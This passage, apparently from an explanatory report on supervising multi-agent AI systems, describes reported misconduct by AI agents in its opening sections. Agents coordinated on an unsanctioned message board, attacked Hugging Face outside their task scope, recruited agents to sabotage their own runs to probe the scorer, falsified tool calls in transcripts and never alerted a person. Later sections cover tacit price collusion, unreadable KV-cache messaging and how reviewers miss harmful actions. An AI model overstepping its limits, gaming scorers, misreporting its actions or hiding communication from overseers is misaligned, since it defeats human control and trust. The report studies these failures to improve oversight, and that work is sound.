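A delegation tree soon formed, though nobody had designed one. One agent with a large remaining budget became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. The agents also developed rules for shared resources, with named owners and words such as HOLD and VETO. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

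The coordinator assigned some agents as recruiters to persuade others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' own tasks but might help the group learn about the scorer. Recruiters mostly approached agents that were about to run out of budget. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead.

The board's influence was clearest in the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began in earnest on 11 July. Over 90% joined in, most within hours. Many had recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out, and a few others limited what they did.

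Agents sometimes asked the board for permission as if it had authority over them. One wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset and asked the others to consent or object. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead.

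No agent alerted a person. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that had tried to, and found between three and six that had briefly considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to do it, though they hadn't looked for one.

METR's evidence doesn't establish how much of the agents' misbehavior came from the board's influence and how much from their existing tendencies. Many were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily. The board clearly gave them abilities they lacked alone. An agent that stops running when it submits its answer can't use anything it learns at that point, but it can leave the information on the board for others.

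### When people noticed

According to an OpenAI presentation, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. By 26 June, agents were leaving messages for one another in the software store. Their heavy use of the store caused an outage on 4 July, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations and replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and a new board appeared the following evening.

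The investigation began because the volume of traffic had grown large enough to break something, which people could notice without reading any messages.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but most had already stopped. A large group, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was. Its report doesn't include the date when anyone at OpenAI first saw the new board, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope. METR studied a copy of the board from 20 July, with entries up to 19 July. Some of the later entries came from a new group of agents that had found the board and adopted the first group's practice of signing messages.

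### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, most of them selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR, and later OpenAI, traced a sample of messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them and found that this set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The set was also skewed, because the search had favoured agents that did certain recognisable things. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, selected by a simple search for any contact with the board. METR tested this larger collection on 100 random messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and identified the agent behind nearly all of the others.

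That good result applies to only one board. The agents also exchanged information in other parts of the software store, on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. METR thinks these channels carried a small minority of the communication, but it can't be sure it found every channel.

The agents also falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR couldn't rule out subtler falsification, which would be harder to find. Falsification is a more serious problem for an auditor than a missing message, because a trace is useful only if the actions in it happened.

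METR also had far too much text to read, with some transcripts running to many millions of tokens, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise them. That model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors no competent person would have made, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents were lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The agreed scope also excluded several relevant questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents attacked anyone else.

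### How far this applies to ordinary products

Unlike in an ordinary supervising-agent product, no person made a request and no agent supervised the others. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally block hacking, many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents could run for days. Four agents handling a refund have a task they can finish and little reason to look for help elsewhere, so the 90% figure is almost no evidence of how they would behave.

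Some of it does carry over to the shop. The agents could communicate without a messaging tool because the access that let them install software was enough. Even if the shop gives each specialist only the tools its job requires, the specialists may still be able to write to one another in a customer database, a ticket system or a shared folder. The channel also doesn't have to be secret, since any employee who opened the record could see the note about store credit.

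An agent can also receive instructions without a supervising agent. The agents on the board followed assignments from senders they knew only by name, and anyone who could post could use any name. An agent in the shop might likewise follow instructions in a customer's record, whether another agent, an employee or the customer wrote them. This is the confused deputy problem again, but here the stray instruction can also come from another agent.

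### Sellers that coordinate through a public price list

There were messages to find on OpenAI's board, but agents in a pricing experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026 appear to have coordinated without any. Three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market. All paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. The market was a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. If sellers with the same costs compete, undercutting should push the price down to about 10.

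When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. An auditor with access to the channel could easily have found the agreement.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

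A price list is enough because it shows each seller what the others have done, and each can respond in the next round. Suppose four sellers charge 15 and share 100 buyers equally. Each earns

(15 − 10) × 100 ÷ 4 = 125

per round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all 100 buyers and earns 499, but only once. If the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, nobody earns anything after that. Four rounds at the higher price would have brought in 500, so undercutting doesn't pay if the game lasts at least four rounds and the sellers expect this response. None of them has to propose anything.

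Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in full competition would also post identical prices, close to the wholesale price of 10. Colluding sellers would keep prices further above cost, but Anthropic's brief account omits the prices the agents charged once they had no direct channel, as well as which models were used and how many times the experiment was run. Anthropic calls the second result collusion, which is plausible given the first, but has published little evidence for it.

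Agents on the same model tend to make the same choices, which could also keep prices aligned without any seller responding to another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Making the same choice hurt every agent in that experiment, but in the market it would have helped the sellers and hurt the buyers.

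An audit of messages can't detect either kind of coordination. Each seller's trace would show an agent reading a public list and setting a price, as honest sellers also do. An auditor would have to compare prices with costs across all the sellers, and no single company would normally have that information.

### Passing internal states instead of text

The agents described so far communicated through text or public prices, which a person could read if they knew where to look. Researchers are also developing ways for models to exchange the numbers they compute internally, without converting them to text.

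A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers (1,024 in the smallest model of the open Qwen3 family) and processes these lists through a series of layers. At each layer, it also stores two more lists for every token, the key and the value, in the KV cache so it can refer back to earlier tokens without processing them again. To write, the model turns its latest list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, and the reader sees only that token.

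Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected pairs of small open models through their caches. Both models read the same question. A separate trained network then converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and adds it to the second's own. For each layer *n*, with *C* for the receiving model's cache, *S* for the matching layer of the other's and *F* for the trained network, the result is

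new cacheₙ = *C*ₙ + *F*ₙ(*C*ₙ, *S*ₙ).

On four multiple-choice tests, the cache method was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate on average than having the first model write out its analysis for the second, depending on the pair of models. It was also faster. In one pairing, the cache method took 445 milliseconds per question and the text method took 1,596, mostly because the first model had to write 80 tokens one after another.

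Most of the gain in accuracy over text didn't depend on information from a different model, and probably came from the trained network and the extra processing. When Fu and colleagues paired the receiving model with a different model, it averaged 48.0% on the four tests, compared with 42.6% when it received that model's analysis as text. Paired with a copy of itself, it still averaged 46.4%.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* by removing text from the agents' reasoning too. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver take turns, all running on the same model. At each step, an agent makes a small correction to its latest list of numbers and feeds it back in as the next input, instead of picking a token. After up to 80 steps, it hands its entire cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. The method needs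 no training.

Across nine benchmarks, the researchers report average accuracy gains over text-based teams of 2.8% for this arrangement and 4.6% for one in which three subject experts report to a summariser. Both kinds of team ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast as the text-based teams and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens. The accuracy gains seem to be relative, not percentage-point, increases. In the 24 comparisons the paper prints for the first arrangement, the average difference is about 1.5 percentage points, and the text-based teams did slightly better in four. The savings in time and tokens are much larger and more consistent, and seem the likelier reason for a company to adopt the method.

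Later work keeps the same basic design. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also uses four agents that run on one model, and it describes what agent *i* passes on as

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ input ⊕ reasoning,

where *M*ᵢ₋₁ is everything the agent received, ⊕ means "followed by", and the last two terms are the cache from its own instructions and its own wordless reasoning. The memory grows at every step. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that link models from different families, including one that feeds a model's reasoning into another through the part that normally handles images.

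### Why nobody can read such a message

Anyone with the key can read OpenAI's encrypted task messages as ordinary text, but a cache consists of numbers rather than text, and their meaning depends on the model that uses them.

Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that converts an agent's internal reasoning into text, which would help a developer find a mistake. But the text might leave out a lot. They calculate that, under certain assumptions, one step of internal reasoning in a Qwen3 model can carry as much information as 236 to 471 tokens, depending on the model's size. This is a theoretical maximum, and a real step may carry much less. Still, a sentence or two per step couldn't be a full record, and a reader couldn't check what was missing.

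Filtering would be harder too. If the supervising agent in the refund case passed its whole cache to the messages specialist, the specialist would receive the fraud team's note along with the amounts. A test by Fu and colleagues suggests that deleting the part of the cache that came from the note wouldn't be enough. A model scored 58.4% on questions without help and 63.4% with worked examples. When the researchers let the model process the examples and the question together and then deleted the examples' part of the cache, it still scored 62.3%. Most of the benefit had already passed into the question's part of the cache, and information from the fraud note could spread in the same way.

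Fu and colleagues list privacy as a possible benefit of their method, because models can exchange information without exposing it as text. This hides a customer's details from anyone who intercepts the exchange, but also from the person who is supposed to check it.

All of this is research so far. The experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and tested them on questions, mathematics and short programs. Fu and colleagues leave complex agent tasks involving tools for future work. Commercial systems such as Qwen's coding tool already reuse caches, but only to save processing, and people can still read the text.

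These methods require access to the models' internal states, so the shop couldn't use them through an interface that returns only text. It could use them with open models on its own computers. A provider that runs all the agents on its own servers could also use them, and its customers would have difficulty telling, because a task message they can't read looks much the same to them whether or not it contains words.

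## How people can supervise a delegation tree

Suppose three agents make 60 tool calls in ten minutes, and a person needs 15 seconds to read and judge each one. Reviewing them all takes

60 × 15 seconds = 15 minutes,

so the review takes longer than the work. At the same rate per agent, a tree of forty agents would make 800 calls in ten minutes, which would take more than three hours to review.

It is more useful to start from how much time the person has. In one minute, a person can review four of the 60 calls, so supervising mostly means choosing which four to review and deciding what happens to the other 56.

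### Why people approve without reading

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most subscription plans, so that a second model reviews risky actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites as a reason that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge.

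Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment and didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The three agents above would make 50 requests in just over eight minutes.

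Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the total to just 89.6%. Anthropic had a product change to justify, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so careful engineers would probably do better at work. Even so, the testers' rate of 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

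Many users respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point skipped permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), examined millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*. The summary also reports that the rate of interruptions rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer reviewing each action and instead stepping in when needed. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if they notice when to step in, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they do.

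### What users say goes wrong

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities for *Babysitting AI Agents*. The title echoes a user's complaint that babysitting an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user hadn't expected or wanted. These posts contained 6,623 reports of failure, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories and seven groups, leaving out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task.

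| Group | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It takes a consequential action without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than the evidence allows |
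| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It disables failing tests so that the rest pass |

Only 42 reports (0.6%) were about delegation itself, such as an agent starting unnecessary subagents or giving them too much access. The low count is weak evidence that delegation is safe, because a user who reads only the final answer may not know when a mistake came from a subagent.

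The shares also depend on what people choose to post, which is more likely to be something unusual or infuriating. Nearly three quarters of the posts that reported a failure came from three communities centred on coding. The researchers set the language model to avoid false alarms, and it found only about two thirds of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

To learn how common the failures were, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories, said whether they had experienced such a failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. How often participants had experienced each category barely correlated with how often it appeared on Reddit. Unprompted recall was also a poor guide to how common failures were. Thirteen of 16 participants had encountered an agent that flattered them excessively,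 but none mentioned flattery when first asked to recall a failure.

Most importantly for supervision, participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and delegating without authority among the more serious and harder to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios from only 14 to 17 people per category, and the study didn't test whether anyone would notice the failures. Only one of 14 people reported having experienced exposed information, but the true number may well be higher because people can't report failures they never noticed.

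Among participants who had experienced a failure, the most common remedy was to change the agent's instructions. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help a person notice when the agent ignores the new instruction.

### Approving the plan or each new agent

Approving a plan interrupts the person once, before the agents act. The person can catch a plan that misreads the request, such as one to refund both charges. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface in which a person can edit the agent's plan before it starts.

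But the agent may not follow the plan. Departures from the expected course of work, including approved plans, made up 11.5% of the failures in the posts Mittal and colleagues studied. The agent also faces choices that arise only during the work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people used Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The person approving the plan would have had no reason to expect the agent to guess a price.

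A person who approves each new agent can catch unnecessary agents, excessive permissions and, if they can read it, a bad task message. Approval doesn't cover what the agent does afterwards. A tree of 40 agents would need 39 approvals, which would take nearly ten minutes at 15 seconds each. This option suits a system with a few known specialists, where a request for another one is unusual enough to deserve attention.

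### Approving only what nobody can undo

Magentic-UI also has "action guards", which require approval before an irreversible action. Claude Code's auto mode applies a similar principle to files. It lets agents edit files inside the project without a check because the user can review the changes through version control. OpenAI (2026) says that in its own use of Codex, it sets a boundary around the agent's working area. The agent can work freely inside the boundary but needs approval from a person or a reviewing agent for steps that cross it, such as contacting an unfamiliar website.

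This is probably the best use of the four reviews, because it covers the payment, the deleted file and the letter to the customer. It delays the work at each of these points, and somebody has to decide in advance which actions need review. It can easily miss an action that only reads data. If the records specialist opens the fraud team's note, nobody reviews it, although the note may then spread to other agents.

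A request can also arrive too late to be useful. The employee sees "Refund $80?" only after the records specialist has decided that the charges are duplicates, so the request should include the facts behind that decision. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted a way to suggest an alternative, because the action guards only let them accept or reject an action.

### Limits and stopping a branch

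Limits on the depth and number of delegations don't require a person's attention. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for agents that run for weeks. By default, the system caps the depth of delegation at three and gives each specialist between five and ten turns. Genkit, a code library for building agents, has a setting that limits how many times a supervising agent can delegate in one turn (*Multi-agent delegation*).

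Such limits catch agents that keep running without making progress, the largest category of reports on Reddit, at 15.4%. They miss mistakes that fit within the limit, such as a wrong refund, which takes only one call. They can also cut off a long job that was going well.

Stopping one branch leaves the others running. In Genkit, when the supervising agent stops a background task, the task's progress stays saved, and the agent can resume it later with new instructions. Stopping a branch doesn't reverse a payment it has already made, and it only helps if somebody notices the problem in time. A person should be able to stop a branch without relying on the supervising agent to pass on the order. Genkit has a separate stop function for each specialist, which a developer could connect to a button.

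### Reading a sample of traces

Reading traces afterwards can't prevent a particular mistake, but it can reveal one that keeps recurring. If a certain mistake occurs in 2% of runs and the software team reads 50 traces chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The reader also has to recognise the mistake. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants recognised roughly half of the wrong answers they reviewed. At that rate, the chance of finding the mistake falls to about 39%, and the team would need to read about 300 traces for a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works much better for common mistakes than for rare ones.

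OpenAI also selects cases for review by their warning signs. When security software reports unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI triage agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. This finds runs that look suspicious, but the letter promising $80 on the card would look ordinary. A random sample might include it.

### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Withholding the explanations keeps the agent from using them to persuade the reviewer to approve something. The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether a detail, such as a job number, came from a real record or the agent made it up.

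In tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark as consent. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

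Delegation makes it harder to judge whether the user consented to an action. A reviewer checking a specialist's actions sees the supervising agent's task message in place of the user's request, so everything in the message looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when the supervising agent delegates it. Suppose the customer's stray sentence has led the supervising agent to order refunds for March and April as well. A reviewer checking the delegation could compare the employee's request for one refund with the task message for three, while a reviewer checking only the payments specialist would see an instruction for three refunds and three matching payments.

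Another check happens when the specialist finishes. The reviewer examines everything the specialist did and attaches a warning to the result if it finds a problem.

The system hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the run. This catches an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, but not a single harmful action that the reviewer mistakes for an authorised one. The reviewer also uses extra tokens. Only the provider can run a reviewer on messages that customers can't read. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

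### How a specialist's question reaches a person

Suppose the payments specialist finds that the customer's card is no longer valid and needs to know whether to give her a bank transfer or store credit. In Springdrift, a specialist can't use the function that asks the human for input. It has to include the question in its result, and the supervising agent decides how to handle the question. Brady's reason is that a delegated agent could otherwise hijack the channel to the operator. A specialist that had read a malicious web page might ask the employee for her password.

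In Genkit, a specialist can pause with an "interrupt", a request for outside input. The request goes to the supervising agent as the output of a tool call. It doesn't automatically reach the user, so the builder has to write instructions telling the supervising agent when to ask them.

The supervising agent also can't continue the interrupted run, because that would mean answering the interrupt. If the employee chooses a bank transfer, the supervising agent has to give the specialist a new, more self-contained task that includes her answer. If the specialist had already returned $16 to the gift card before it stopped to ask about the other $64, the supervising agent would have to mention that in the new task, or the specialist might refund the $16 twice. By contrast, a failed run can continue from its saved progress if the specialist stores its sessions.

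### One point of contact and its cost

Letting only the supervising agent speak to the person has advantages. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that a hierarchy makes it clear who is responsible and keeps oversight manageable, while agents that work as equals are harder to audit. The supervising agent can also answer simple questions itself and combine the rest into one interruption, as two participants in the first Magentic-UI study requested.

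The supervising agent risks becoming the only judge of which doubts matter. It may answer a question using an assumption, or reduce "I couldn't search the old archive" to "no other order found". Suppose, for illustration, that each agent passes on 90% of the doubts it receives. A doubt that has to pass through three agents then reaches the person about 73% of the time (0.9³). At any rate below 100%, the loss grows with the number of agents a doubt must pass through.

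When a tool fails during a specialist's work in Springdrift, the software records the error and adds a warning that the result may be unreliable, even if the specialist doesn't mention the failure. The supervising agent receives this warning but can still leave it out of its answer to the person. Brady tested the system with one operator over 23 days, which is little evidence of how well the design works elsewhere.

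A builder could extend this by having software copy certain types of warning directly to the employee's screen. The supervising agent could add an explanation but not remove the warning. The list of types should be short (a failed search, a missing approval, a payment that differs from the request), because the employee will soon ignore a screen that always shows ten warnings. Giving the warnings a fixed format would also prevent a compromised specialist from sending her arbitrary text. For most systems, this seems better than letting every agent interrupt her or relying on the supervising agent to pass on every doubt.

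### Interfaces for watching several agents

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a display that shows the person's goals first and the agents' work only on request. For a trip to San Francisco, the user sees goals for the flight, the hotel and the itinerary, and can correct them before work begins. If the flight clashes with an evening show, the interface highlights both, suggests fixes and pauses only the affected branches. The user can open a panel to see which agents are involved.

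OrchVis also checks each goal against hard constraints, which the result must meet, and soft ones, which are preferences. It reports whether the goal has been achieved and a score,

*S* = (hard constraints met ÷ all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met ÷ all soft constraints),

where λ sets the weight of preferences. The score can mislead by itself. With λ = 0.5, a refund that met three of four hard constraints and every preference would score 1.25, while one that met all four hard constraints and no preferences would score 1. The person should therefore see any broken hard constraint separately.

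Zhou reports no user test of OrchVis and lists user studies as future work, so it is unknown whether the display helps people find mistakes. The closest evidence comes from three studies of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Magentic-UI shows a list of steps rather than a tree of agents, and each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants found the record of steps long and repetitive. The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the process and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the gap is only suggestive, but several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A tree diagram might have the same effect, since it can show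 that the right specialists did their jobs in the right order even when one of them used the wrong price.

The third study compared the standard display with a new one that added linked requirements and assumptions to the full record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the standard one. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one, though with so few people this difference could be chance. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

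The extra confidence may have come from the green check marks beside completed requirements. The researchers added the marks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even if the agent had wrongly reported completing it. Mittal and colleagues recommend showing evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots, which would help only if people looked at it.

### What the employee should see in the refund case

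The employee doesn't need to follow the agents' conversation. She needs to see the decisions that she is responsible for and that the shop can't easily reverse:

| Decision | How the shop should handle it |
|---|---|
| Are the charges duplicates? | The employee sees both charges, their order numbers and any search that failed |
| Where does the money go? | She sees $64 to the card and $16 to the gift card, and chooses an alternative if the card is no longer valid |
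| What does the letter promise? | She sees the draft beside the refund amounts |
| Should the shop refund March and April too? | Software blocks the payments, and she sees the customer's sentence as a quotation |
| Which records do the agents read? | Permissions set the limits, and the software team samples traces |
| Who does each step, and with what instructions? | The supervising agent decides, and a second model compares each task message with her request |
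| What happens if the bank rejects the refund? | The case returns to her, because she still owns it |

The first three decisions fit on one screen, so she can handle them all in one interruption. The amounts and order numbers should come directly from the shop's database, not from the supervising agent's summary. Once she approves, the payments specialist can issue the refund, and software can release the letter only if the final amounts match the draft.

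Reading this screen properly might take a minute, which is reasonable for one refund. For a hundred refunds a day it would take an hour and forty minutes, and she would probably start approving them without reading. The shop could let software approve small refunds when both charges have the same order number and nobody has refunded either. She would see only the cases not covered by those rules.

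The shop should also test whether her review works. It could tell her that it runs such tests, then occasionally show her a practice refund in which the two charges have different order numbers. If she approves several of these, her review isn't catching the error, and the shop should show her fewer requests or make the order numbers easier to compare.
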